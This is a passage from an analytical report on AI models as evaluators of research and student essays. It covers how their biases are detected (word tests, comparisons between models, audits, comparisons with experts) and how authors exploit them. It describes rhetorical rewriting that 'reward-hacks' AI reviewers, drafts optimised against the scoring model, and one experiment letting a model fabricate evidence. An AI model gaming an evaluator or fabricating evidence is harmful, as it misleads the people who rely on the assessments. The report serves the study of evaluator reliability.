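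The model might be penalising features of East Asian writers' English that the marking criteria don't mention, or the European essays might be better within each band, since each band covers a range of marks. Gayed's counts allow a rough check of the second explanation. If each group's marks follow a bell curve that fits its share of low, medium and high essays, a perfect evaluator would still score the European essays higher by about 0.02 in the low band, 0.09 in the medium band and 0.2 in the high band. Coarse bands could therefore explain much of the gap in the high band but little of it in the other two.

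Random error in the human marks would explain some of the rest. The European writers had higher marks overall, so a low mark for one of their essays is more likely to be a mistake. The remaining difference is plausible evidence of bias, but confirming that would require the original human marks. Gayed found no sign that the number of training essays from each language explained the pattern. Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of training essays, but the model scored Korean speakers' essays low for their band and Spanish speakers' essays high.

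*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) found that non-native writers' essays had larger scoring errors than native writers' essays when the model correctly inferred the writer's first language, and smaller errors when it didn't. This is a correlation, and essays with obvious signs of another language may also be harder to mark. But the result suggests that deleting the student's name and nationality would not be enough to prevent bias.

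### Prompts that favour one school of thought

An organisation can also introduce bias through its own instructions. *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?* (Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda, 2025) tested this on competing paradigms in sociology, schools of thought that disagree about what counts as good research. ChatGPT-4o mini scored each article with a neutral prompt and with prompts that told it to follow the article's paradigm or a rival one. Some prompts also told it to oppose the other side. The REF criteria stayed the same across all prompts.

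The first study used 1,490 articles from eight pairs of paradigms that ChatGPT had suggested. Articles from 14 of the 16 paradigms got their lowest average score when the model followed the rival paradigm and opposed theirs. Scores were only slightly higher when the model followed the article's own paradigm than with the neutral prompt, so hostile prompts lowered scores more than favourable ones raised them. However, ChatGPT had also written the searches for the articles, and only 66% of a sample that Thelwall checked belonged to the intended paradigm.

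The second study used 3,940 articles and better searches, and 87% of a checked sample belonged to the right paradigm. Its prompts described a belief without naming the paradigm, with an instruction to "attach less value" to the other belief instead of opposing it. These prompts still produced the lowest average score for seven of the ten paradigms. Interpretive research, which studies how people make sense of their world, was affected most. Its scores fell sharply when the prompt expressed the belief that science can measure social facts objectively.

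Thelwall and colleagues found no written report that justified a low score by the article's paradigm, so reading the reports is a poor way to check for this problem. A better way is to score the same articles with a neutral prompt and compare the averages for each paradigm. In most cases, the neutral prompt gave competing paradigms similar scores, but without expert scores nobody can tell whether the articles deserved similar scores.

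### Choosing a correction

Using one conversion for all papers leaves these biases in place. Adding the suspected feature to the conversion can remove the average bias, but only with enough anchors to estimate the feature's effect. With the numbers from the writing-style example, an organisation would need about 1,400 anchors for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 stars per standard deviation of complexity. Detecting an effect three times as large would take only about 160.

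| Suspected bias | Adding the feature to the conversion | Hiding information or changing the prompt | Main cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication year | Can work if the anchors cover all years | Giving the date might help, but this needs testing | Experts must score older papers |
| Country | Can work with expert scores for each country | Removing affiliations helps only if the model reacts to them | Many anchors, or the loss of real differences |
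| Field | Can work with expert scores for each field | Little to hide, since the text reveals the field | Anchors in every field |
| Abstract length or complexity | Can work, with separate estimates by field | Kousha and Thelwall suggest telling the model to ignore style, but did not test it | Hundreds of anchors or more |
| First-author gender | Can work, but gives men and women different scores for the same raw score | Hiding names leaves differences tied to topic or method | Finding and correcting the underlying cause |
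| First language | Can work, but gives identical essays different marks | The writing can reveal the language | Hard to justify to students |
| Author prestige | Usually unnecessary | Removing names and affiliations helps | Cheap, but models may still identify authors |
| AI-use statement | Usually unnecessary | Removing the statement works | Almost none |
| Paradigm favoured by the prompt | Possible, but rewriting the prompt is simpler | Neutral wording helps | Scoring the anchor set again and refitting |

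Adjusting scores directly for gender or first language is the hardest choice to defend. If the evaluator underrates interview studies, and women conduct more of them, a correction for interview studies would help everyone who uses that method. A correction for gender would also raise women's scores for laboratory work that the evaluator already scores accurately.

### Comparison with human reviewers and citation counts

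People who defend AI evaluators point out that human reviewers are biased too. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at a leading economics journal, in which hiding authors' identities lowered the acceptance rate for authors from top-ranked institutions. They also cite an analysis of 145 journals that found no systematic disadvantage for women, so the evidence about human bias is mixed. No human reviewers scored the papers in their own experiment, so they acknowledge that they can't tell whether GPT-4o mini's preference for prestige was larger or smaller than people's.

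Researchers have directly compared the biases of language models and humans in only a few cases. ChatGPT's scores were more strongly associated with complex writing than one academic's scores were in all six fields. Citation counts had a weaker and usually negative association with complexity in many biomedical and physical science fields. ChatGPT looks worse than both alternatives on this measure. Cheong and colleagues (2025), cited by Leysen and colleagues, added a line to a news article saying that its author had used AI tools. This slightly lowered ratings from both human readers and two language models.

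Older papers tend to have more citations because they have had more time to collect them, while ChatGPT gives newer papers higher scores. Citation analysts correct for this by comparing papers from the same field and year, and the same method works for ChatGPT. Men's papers had a small advantage in citations in 21 fields and in ChatGPT's rankings relative to departmental averages in 23, so replacing citations with ChatGPT would not obviously help women.

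Human and AI reviewers also criticise different parts of a paper. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, found that 8.4% of the weaknesses in human reviews for ICLR 2021 to 2024 involved the appendix. For four current models reviewing ICLR 2027 papers, the share was 62%. The comparison is imperfect because the papers differed, the AI sample required longer appendices, and a model decided which section each criticism referred to. The study didn't measure whether this focus changed the scores.

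Such comparisons are becoming harder because recent human reviews may already contain some of the biases that researchers want to measure in AI reviews. In reviews that people submitted for ICLR 2027, the share of weaknesses involving the appendix rose to 27.6%, probably because many reviewers had used AI.

A cleaner test would give human experts and evaluators the same altered papers. An evaluator can score both versions of a paper without remembering the first, but a human expert can't, so each version needs a different expert. If single experts' scores have a standard deviation of 0.9 stars and a reliability of 0.5, the test would need about 160 papers, each read by two experts (one for each version), to have an 80% chance of detecting a human bias of 0.2 stars. Detecting a bias of 0.1 stars with the same probability would take about 635 papers and 1,270 readings.

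## Searching for biases nobody has listed

Each test in the previous section checked for a bias chosen in advance, such as one related to abstract length or the author's university. A good overall fit is weak evidence against biases that nobody has thought to test, because a bias against a small topic hardly changes the overall figures. Suppose converted scores have a typical error of 0.6 stars, and the evaluator also scores papers on one topic 0.2 stars too low. If that topic makes up 2% of submissions, the bias lowers the average for all papers by only 0.004 stars and raises the typical error from 0.6 to 0.6007. A bias of a full star would raise the typical error only to 0.62.

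Broad agreement with experts can also hide a failure to make finer distinctions. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three models' ratings of 300 ICLR 2026 submissions with human ratings and the final decisions. The models' ratings broadly matched the decisions to accept or reject, but none of the models reproduced the gap in human ratings between papers accepted as posters and those chosen for talks.

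### How many papers a search needs

A random anchor set of 200 papers will contain about four on a topic that makes up 2% of submissions. With an error of 0.6 stars per paper, the margin of error for their average is 0.59 stars, and a bias of 0.2 has only about a 10% chance of reaching statistical significance. The number of papers on the topic needed for an 80% chance is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{2.8\times 0.6}{0.2}\right)^2 \approx 71$$

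where σ is the error per paper, δ is the bias, 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 sets the 80% chance. A random anchor set would need about 71/0.02, or 3,550 papers, to include that many.

An organisation that already suspects bias on a particular topic can give experts 71 papers on it. Otherwise, it has to check every topic. If there are 50 topics of equal size, testing each at the 5% level will produce two or three false alarms on average, even if the evaluator has no biases. The Bonferroni correction prevents most of these by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. This replaces 1.96 with 3.29 in the formula, which raises the requirement to 154 papers per topic, or 7,700 expert readings across all 50.

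Experts can read fewer papers if a search of the evaluator's own scores first identifies suspicious patterns, because they then read only the papers in the suspicious groups. Confirming or dismissing five suspected biases this way would take about 106 papers each, or 530 readings in total.

### Word tests on 73,489 articles

Thelwall's 2026 study shows how to search without choosing suspects in advance. He took the 15 largest life-science journals from the publisher MDPI and drew up to 5,000 random articles from each. The articles date from 2020 to 2023, mostly before researchers began writing with AI. For every word in the titles and abstracts, he tested whether it was more common in articles scoring above the median or in the rest. If the two groups are the same size, the test statistic is

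$$\chi^2 = \frac{N\,(p_{\text{high}}-p_{\text{low}})^2}{4\,p\,(1-p)}$$

where *N* is the number of articles, $p_{\text{high}}$ and $p_{\text{low}}$ are the shares of each group that contain the word, and *p* is its share overall. For a single word, any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. "Questionnaire" scored 662. Because testing thousands of words would produce many chance results, Thelwall used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the words it reports.

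The table shows how often some of these words appeared in higher- and lower-scoring articles when the models read only titles and abstracts.

| Word | GPT-OSS-120B: higher-scoring | GPT-OSS-120B: lower-scoring | Gemma 3 27B: higher-scoring | Gemma 3 27B: lower-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| we | 55.5% | 39.1% | 55.1% | 38.3% |
| virus | 8.7% | 3.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% |
| gene | 13.6% | 7.4% | 13.1% | 7.5% |
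| cells | 18.1% | 11.0% | 18.1% | 10.4% |
| questionnaire | 1.8% | 5.3% | 1.8% | 5.5% |
| hospital | 2.4% | 5.6% | 2.3% | 6.0% |
| objectives | 2.5% | 8.0% | 2.3% | 8.7% |

GPT-OSS-120B also gave relatively high scores to work on proteins, mice and genomes, and low scores to surveys and studies of patients or students. About three-quarters of the articles that mentioned a virus scored above the median, compared with about a quarter of those that mentioned a questionnaire. For articles that mentioned "patients", the share was a little under half. This difference is small, and it is highly significant mainly because the sample is so large. When Thelwall grouped the articles into 25 clusters by wording, virus research had the highest average score, while articles about Covid-19 and health had the lowest.

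Differences between journals could explain some of this. *Viruses* may be more selective than *Healthcare*, for example, so Thelwall repeated the test within each journal. "We" was associated with higher scores in 11 of the 15 journals, and "gene" and "mice" in four. "Patients" was associated with lower scores in six journals, "students" in three and "questionnaire" in two. "Cells" was associated with higher scores in two journals and lower scores in two others, so its overall advantage may come largely from differences between journals. But these tests used far fewer articles and could easily have missed real effects.

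These patterns may not be biases, because earlier research suggests that experts also give lower scores to patient studies, surveys and education research. Words such as "objectives", "methods" and "conclusions" may reflect an article's format more than its topic, because they are common headings in structured abstracts, which some journals require.

### When two models disagree

Comparing two models can reveal bias without any expert scores. Let $b_1(t)$ and $b_2(t)$ be the average amounts by which the two models' scores exceed the experts' scores on topic *t*. The average difference between the models is then

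$$\overline{g_1 - g_2} = b_1(t) - b_2(t)$$

The expert scores cancel out when one model's errors are subtracted from the other's. If the models systematically differ on the topic, they can't both match the experts, so at least one is biased, though the comparison can't show which. If they differ by 0.2 stars, at least one must be off by 0.1 or more.

Thelwall subtracted each article's Gemma score from its GPT-OSS score and ran the word test on the differences. He split the differences at their median to remove the effect of Gemma's generally higher scores. GPT-OSS gave relatively higher scores to articles about viruses and genomes, and to those mentioning China, while Gemma gave relatively higher scores to articles about randomised trials and machine learning. The word "accuracy" appeared in 5.6% of the articles that Gemma scored relatively higher and 2.7% of the rest. Thelwall suggests that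 the two companies may have used different training texts, or that one model may give more weight to rigour. He also suggests that one of the models may have learned a positive or negative association with China that is unrelated to research.

Two models can also disagree because one spreads its scores more widely. GPT-OSS's average scores for the 15 journals are about 25% more spread out than Gemma's, so a topic that both models score highly will look like a bias specific to GPT-OSS. In a rough check using the published averages, *Viruses* scores 0.08 stars higher with GPT-OSS than with Gemma, relative to the other journals. Stretching Gemma's averages to the same spread reduces this difference to about 0.05. Calibrating each model separately would remove the part of the disagreement caused by the difference in spread.

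But spread can't explain all the differences. If it did, the words associated with relatively higher Gemma scores would be those associated with low scores from both models, such as "questionnaire" and "objectives". Instead, the top of the list is mostly machine-learning terms. Thelwall's conclusion that at least one model has a topic bias therefore seems sound, although users should put both models on the same scale before judging its size.

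The same reasoning applies when one model scores papers from abstracts and from full texts. A paper has only one expert score, so if adding the full text raises scores more for some topics than others, at least one of the two inputs produces biased scores. Thelwall found such differences for both models. GPT-OSS scored machine-learning papers relatively higher from abstracts and food research relatively higher from full texts. Gemma scored randomised trials relatively higher from abstracts and soil research relatively higher from full texts. Both models scored articles mentioning patients relatively higher from abstracts alone.

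These results mean that at most two of the four combinations of model and input can be free of topic bias. Thelwall concludes that at least one model is biased with both inputs. That is likely, but it doesn't strictly follow, because he compared the two models only on abstracts. For example, GPT-OSS with abstracts and Gemma with full texts could both match the experts.

The cause of the input differences is also unclear. Thelwall suggests that models may be unable to follow complex methods, and may treat a lot of methodological detail as a sign of good work. But then machine-learning papers should gain a lot from the full text, and with GPT-OSS they gained relatively little.

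### Models that share a bias

If both models underrate survey research by the same amount, their scores will agree and comparing them will not reveal the bias. The similar figures for the two models in the table above could mean that both detect the same differences in quality, or that both have the same biases.

An older result illustrates how hard it is to distinguish these explanations. In Thelwall's 2024 test on 51 of his own articles, three OpenAI models' scores for abstracts correlated at 0.70 to 0.88 with each other, but at only 0.57 to 0.68 with his scores. Shared errors would produce this pattern, because models that overrate the same papers agree with each other more than with him. But random error in his own scores would produce it too. If the models' errors are unrelated to each other, the expected correlation between two models is

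$$r_{12} = \frac{r_{1h}\,r_{2h}}{R_h}$$

where $r_{1h}$ and $r_{2h}$ are their correlations with the human scores and $R_h$ is the reliability of those scores.

| Pair of models | Actual correlation | Expected if his scores were perfectly reliable | Reliability at which no shared error is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
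| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.53 |

If the expert's scores were perfectly reliable, the models would have to share a lot of error to explain the three correlations. But a reliability of about 0.53, close to that of a single NeurIPS reviewer in 2014, would explain all three without any shared error. A second expert's scores for the same articles would help to settle whether the models share error.

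Newer models show a wider gap. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that AI reviewers' scores for ICLR 2026 papers correlated at 0.49 with each other and 0.15 with human scores. With a human reliability of 0.18, unrelated errors would produce a correlation of only about 0.13 between the AI reviewers. This suggests shared error, but the sample of 60 papers is too small to rule out a true correlation with humans of 0.30. In that case, unrelated errors would produce a correlation of 0.50 between the AI reviewers.

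Tasks with known answers provide clearer evidence because they largely avoid unreliable human scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. The paper also found strongly correlated errors when 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, but it measured error as the difference from human ratings. A mistaken human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction, so this result may overstate how much error the models share.

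In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) reduced that problem by using questions that had each been answered by 100 people. The questions were about the logical relationship between two sentences. Nine models from seven families were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Differences in question difficulty explained only a small part of this.

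The pattern continues in more recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two AI answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The number of independent judges that *n* models are worth is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

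where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. These three models are worth about 1.4 independent judges, and adding any number of similar ones could never raise this above 1.8. Another panel of ten judges, made from five smaller models with two prompts each, was worth about 3.5.

Judgements with more than two possible answers give similar results. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 errors that a specialised decision model had made with high confidence. The median of three language models' scores gave the same wrong answer on 73 of them, though the human label may have been wrong in some of these cases. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

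None of these studies measured topic bias in research assessment, but they suggest that comparing models will reveal less as models improve. Thelwall notes that larger models seem to differ less, so evidence of bias may be weaker in them or absent. The biases themselves could remain if the models have come to share them. Pairing a leading model with a smaller one may help, because Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of the two kinds. However, many of the disagreements will come from the smaller model's own faults.

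### Patterns in the gaps between experts and models

An organisation can find biases that all models share only by comparing the models with people. To do this, it can run the word test on its anchor set, using the gap between expert and converted scores in place of the raw scores. It should search one half of the anchors and test any findings on the other half, because the largest of many gaps is usually partly due to chance.

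Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 conference papers. For ICLR 2025, many models overrated papers on machine-learning systems and causal reasoning by more than papers on neuroscience or reinforcement learning. These estimates are rough because about 300 papers were spread over many areas. In their written reviews, nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to unclear writing than people did, in several cases by 14 to 20 percentage points. Comparing the models only with each other would have given little sign of this difference. The study didn't test whether the difference affected the scores, but if human reviewers mark down unclear papers more heavily than the models do, those papers should be among the ones the models overrate.

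Word tests can miss problems that an expert would recognise on reading the papers. Organisers can select the papers with the largest gaps and ask new experts, who haven't seen either score, to assess them and look for common features. New experts are needed because many of the largest gaps will come from the first expert's mistakes. In the running example, converted scores differ from a single expert's by about 0.66 stars and the experts' reliability is 0.6, so random error in the expert scores accounts for about three-quarters of the squared difference. If the evaluator and one expert are 1.5 stars apart on a paper, the expected gap between the evaluator and a large panel is only about 0.4 stars. The new experts should also read some papers with small gaps, so that they don't mistake a feature of all the papers for the cause of the large gaps.

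If the original experts wrote reports, comparing these with the model's reports can show what the model overlooked. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, did this for 98 health research outputs that a university had assessed in preparation for the REF. They scored each point the experts had made as 1 if a model's report covered it fully, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not at all. Coverage of the experts' positive points averaged 0.76 to 0.79 for outputs the model had scored too low, but coverage of their criticisms averaged only 0.20 to 0.24 for outputs it had scored too high.

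Limited practical impact also made up a larger share of the experts' criticisms (14.5%) than of the models' (3.6%), as did limited international significance (12.9% against 2.0%). The models more often criticised small samples and results that might not generalise. A model that assesses papers this way could overrate careful studies of little practical use, a bias that few people would think to test for. The evidence is limited, because most of the text analysis used an old 8-billion-parameter model and another language model judged the coverage.

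### Random audits of rejected work

If an organisation uses an evaluator to shortlist papers or proposals, experts may see only the shortlist, so they can find weak submissions on it but not strong ones that the evaluator rejected. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that checking accepted items, however many, cannot usefully limit the number of good ones a filter may have missed. To get a useful limit, someone has to sample the rejected items.

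US courts already use this kind of check when a company has to search its records for evidence. The law firm Sidley describes a patent dispute in which one side had to do "elusion testing", reviewing a random sample of the documents that its search had not returned or its reviewers had set aside.

An audit of a sample can find no mistakes even when the evaluator has made some. Suppose an evaluator rejects 1,000 papers, and experts read 100 of them at random without finding one that deserved to pass. At 95% confidence, the evaluator could still have wrongly rejected up to 28 papers. To rule out ten or more wrongful rejections, experts would have to read about 260 papers and find none. In general, the number of papers experts must read is proportional to the number rejected divided by the number of mistakes to be ruled out.

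Auditing only the scores that the evaluator seems unsure about can miss biases, because an evaluator can be consistently wrong about a topic while giving nearly the same score every time. Random audits don't depend on the evaluator's confidence. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses random auditing as a baseline for this reason, but also shows how much checking it would take to correct errors this way. To guarantee that no more than 5% of decisions are both wrong and unchecked, however bad the AI, people would have to check 95% of them. A small random audit can therefore estimate how often the evaluator wrongly rejects work and provide examples, but it will leave most mistakes uncorrected.

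### Reading the evaluator's reasons

An evaluator's written reports are easy to search, and sometimes they reveal a questionable standard directly. A report might criticise an interview study for having no control group, for example. But models also respond to features that they don't mention. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested for this in decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. For each task, a language model read 30 examples and proposed features that might affect the decision. The software then created two versions of each application, one that emphasised the feature and one that removed or reversed it, and compared the results using

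$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

where *b* is the number of applications accepted only in the first version and *c* the number accepted only in the second. The method applied a Bonferroni correction and discarded features that the model often gave as a reason.

All seven models responded to features that they rarely or never gave as reasons. Some, such as gender and ethnicity, were familiar from earlier studies, but others were new. QwQ-32B was 4 percentage points more likely to choose applicants who spoke Spanish, for a job that didn't require it. Two versions of Gemma 3 were 3 to 4 points more likely to approve a loan when the application had a formal tone. When Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to follow 40 hidden biases, the method found 34.

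*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) starts from an evaluator model's mistakes instead. A second model rewrites the worse of two answers to exploit a known bias, such as a preference for longer answers. If the evaluator prefers the rewritten answer, it has to explain its choice, and the second model searches the explanation for new biases. This produced a list of 14 to 48 biases for each of seven small models, including a tendency to overvalue anything new. That could matter in research assessment, where originality is one of the criteria. But the method keeps any proposed bias that raises the error rate on a test set, even slightly, so some of those listed are probably due to chance.

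Neither study used research papers, but Arcuschin and colleagues' method could help explain some of Thelwall's results. For example, scoring the same abstracts with and without "we" would show whether the word itself raises scores or is just more common in stronger papers. A preference for virus research would be harder to test, because nobody can turn a survey of students into a virus study and keep everything else the same.

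Reports also don't reliably show what determined the score. When Preiss and Yang gave models the experts' score, many of the models' scores moved towards it, and the balance of praise and criticism in their reports changed too. Reading reports from several models adds less than reading reports from several people, because models repeat each other's criticisms more often. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, which studied *Nature*-family papers, found that 20.9% of paired criticisms from different models made the same point about a paper, compared with 3.4% for different human reviewers.

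### Biases that would escape every search

If all available models underrate a very rare kind of work, comparing them won't reveal the bias, and random anchors and audits will include too few examples to detect it. For a topic that makes up 0.1% of submissions, detecting a bias of 0.2 stars would take about 71,000 random anchors, of which about 71 would be on the topic. A university may not have that many papers on it. Nobody will run the experiment that could find the bias unless someone suspects it or a model happens to suggest it.

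Opposite errors within a topic can also hide a bias. Suppose every model overrates routine surveys and underrates inventive ones by the same amount. The average score for survey research will be correct, and the word "questionnaire" will not be associated with a gap between expert and model scores. Experts reading the papers with the largest gaps might notice the pattern if the models' errors were a star or more, but if they were only 0.2 stars, random errors in the experts' own scores would hide it.

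Finally, the experts may share the models' bias. If both overrate fashionable methods, comparing their scores won't reveal it, and under the definition used so far the evaluator isn't biased. Finding the problem would require a standard other than expert opinion, such as whether other researchers could later reproduce the results.

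## Anticipating how people respond when the scores count

A trial usually tests an evaluator on papers whose authors had no reason to please it. Once scores affect promotions or funding, authors gain one, and reviewers and institutions may change their behaviour too. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, connect this to Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If strong papers usually describe their evidence confidently, an evaluator that rewards confident description will do well in a trial, but worse once researchers with weak papers learn to write the same way.

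People's responses can distort the scores with little effect on the usual accuracy figures. Suppose raw scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 stars and correlate at 0.68 with expert scores, as in the earlier regression example. Half of the authors, regardless of paper quality, then rewrite their abstracts and gain 0.15 raw stars. The correlation falls only to 0.66, but conversion roughly doubles the gain, so a paper with a rewritten abstract now scores about 0.3 stars above an equally good paper without one. Refitting the conversion corrects the average but leaves almost all of that gap. If every author gained the same amount, refitting would correct the scores, but the extra work would still be wasted.

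### Writing to please the evaluator

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, measured which kinds of rewriting raise scores. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, changing one presentation feature at a time, with instructions to preserve the methods, results and scientific meaning. Five models then scored the originals and the rewrites. The table shows the average change in overall rating.

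| Feature | Change when strengthened | Change when weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons in the results | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Boldness about novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Formal technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complex words and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

A paper that was bold about its novelty scored 0.54 points higher than a cautious version of the same paper, and about two-thirds of that difference came from a penalty for caution. Authors would therefore have a reason to delete qualifications as well as to boast. Complex wording made almost no difference, which suggests that the association between complex abstracts and high ChatGPT scores has some other cause, at least for these newer models. Authors might also gain by writing longer abstracts, since Thelwall and Kurt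 attribute part of their advantage to the extra text.

The effects depended heavily on the models. Strengthening all six features at once raised scores substantially when Opus 4.8 did the rewriting but hardly at all when GPT-5.5 did. The rewriting models could also change tables and the interpretation of results, so some edits may have gone beyond presentation.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports a simpler test, in which a model received a paper and an AI review of it and rewrote the paper in one go. AI scores rose by an average of 0.45 on a ten-point scale across 60 papers and several combinations of models and prompts. The rewrites mostly added hedging and emphatic words, and some included interpretations that the results didn't support. Its authors conclude that the rewriting games the evaluators, but no human experts scored the two versions.

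Some rewriting helps human readers. In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that revises a paper's text to raise its predicted citations, with instructions not to alter the experimental results. Human experts preferred the revised version 79% of the time. This is a reason not to treat every gain in an AI score as false, though an expert who prefers the clearer version wouldn't necessarily give it a higher mark for originality or rigour. These experiments establish that AI rewriting can raise AI scores, but not that expert scores would stay the same, because none of them had experts grade both versions on the evaluator's scale.

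Decisions by human panels provide mixed, indirect evidence. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) examined confidential grant proposals from two large US universities. At the National Institutes of Health, proposals with heavy model use were about 4 percentage points more likely to win funding than those with light use, after controlling for the investigator. It found no significant association at the National Science Foundation.

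It is also unclear whether evaluators favour text that AI wrote from the start. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers accepted 78% of AI-written papers and 49% of human-written ones. But *AiraXiv* (2026), which describes a publishing platform with AI reviewers, reports that AI-generated submissions received lower AI scores than human-written ones, both among papers that human experts accepted and among those they rejected.

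Authors have also tried to manipulate scores through the submitted text itself, which most conferences forbid.

### Testing drafts on the same model

An applicant who can use the institution's model, or one like it, can score several drafts and submit the best. Part of the apparent gain will be luck. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 stars between runs, the highest of ten scores for equally good drafts will on average be about 0.6 stars above their true average. The institution can remove that luck by scoring the submitted draft again and averaging several new runs, but features that consistently raise the model's score will still count.

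In *AppliedScientist* (2026), a system repeatedly revised 30 papers in response to reviews, and the average AI score rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for the best revision of each paper. Picking the best revision exaggerates the improvement. A second AI reviewer, which had not guided the revisions, also gave later versions higher scores, and *AppliedScientist* treats this as evidence that the papers themselves had improved. It is good evidence that the higher scores were not just luck, but the two reviewers could share the same preferences.

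Hatzel and colleagues restricted the editing more tightly, allowing only cosmetic changes. One model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed and edited 984 language-technology papers for ten rounds. Scores rose for 36% of the papers and fell for 22%. When the model rescored unedited papers, scores rose for 27% and fell for 28%, so the edits had a real but small effect. The effect was larger among papers that human reviewers had rejected, where scores rose for 42% and fell for 19%. Allowing the model to fabricate evidence worked no better than cosmetic editing. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the added material may have made papers inconsistent, or that the model's safeguards kept it from inventing much.

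Applicants may benefit less than they hope from access to the evaluator. Li and colleagues found that rewriting guided by an AI review did not consistently beat a second round of rewriting without a review, and that gains shrank after the second round. Keeping the institution's model secret would offer limited protection, because applicants can get much of the same gain by rewriting without a review.

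Some authors revise their papers in response to AI feedback. During a short conference run on the AiraXiv platform, authors updated about 19% of submissions, and the new versions generally had higher AI scores. The authors may have fixed real faults, and those who revised may differ from those who didn't.

### Moving towards topics the model favours

Bias towards a topic can change what a university studies even if no researcher changes topic. Suppose two groups of researchers are equally good, but the evaluator scores work on one group's topic 0.2 stars too high. If converted scores have a standard deviation of 0.61 stars, as in the earlier example, and the university promotes the top fifth, it will promote about 25% of the favoured group and 15% of the other. Younger researchers will notice who gets promoted, and some will choose the favoured topic.

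This effect is still a prediction, because the word tests described earlier show which topics score higher but not whether researchers have responded. Thelwall (2025), in *Research quality evaluation by AI in the era of large language models*, adds that models may undervalue unusual contributions and culturally specific work. If so, scoring would push researchers towards more mainstream work.

Panels may also react to AI-written applications in ways that favour established topics. Trattner and LaRosa (2026) argue in *AI exposes what grant review really measures* that as polished prose becomes less informative, panels may rely more on preliminary data and track records. They compare a project on news systems in a little-studied language with one on a widely used English-language system that already has data and partners. The English-language project looks more feasible each time, so the other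 language stays little studied. This could happen even if no AI model scored the applications.

### Human reviewers who see the AI score

If experts see an AI evaluator's score before giving their own, they may move towards it. Suppose two experts' scores correlate at 0.5 with each other and at 0.4 with the evaluator's, and all three sets of scores have the same spread. If both experts then give the evaluator's score a weight of 30%, their correlation with each other and with the evaluator rises to 0.67. The evaluator now looks more accurate and the experts more reliable, although nobody has assessed the papers any better. A conversion fitted to these scores would partly calibrate the evaluator against its own scores.

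*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the largest experiment on model use in peer review, found no general shift in scores. It compared reviewers at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with more than 24,000 submissions, who were randomly assigned either to a ban on language models or to rules allowing limited help from them. Average paper scores were 3.31 and 3.32, respectively, and acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. Reviews were slightly longer when the rules allowed models.

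However, the permissive rules allowed reviewers to use a model only to understand papers and polish their own text. They prohibited asking a model to judge a paper, so the experiment didn't test how reviewers respond to seeing an AI score. Many reviewers also broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rules admitted at least one forbidden use. AI scores tend to be higher than human ones, so widespread copying should have raised the average in the permissive group. The average didn't rise, but this is only weak evidence that AI scores don't strongly influence reviewers' scores, since many of the rule-breakers may never have asked for one.

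Observational studies find higher scores in AI-assisted reviews. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) summarises an analysis in which AI-assisted ICLR reviews scored papers about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, estimate a difference of 0.25 points for papers written without AI help. Reviewers who use AI may have been more lenient anyway, so neither figure proves that the model changed their judgements. Sharma and colleagues also found that ratings in fully AI-generated reviews were so tightly clustered that they barely separated good papers from bad ones. People who used AI were much less lenient towards weak papers than the fully AI-generated reviews were, so they were apparently not just copying the model.

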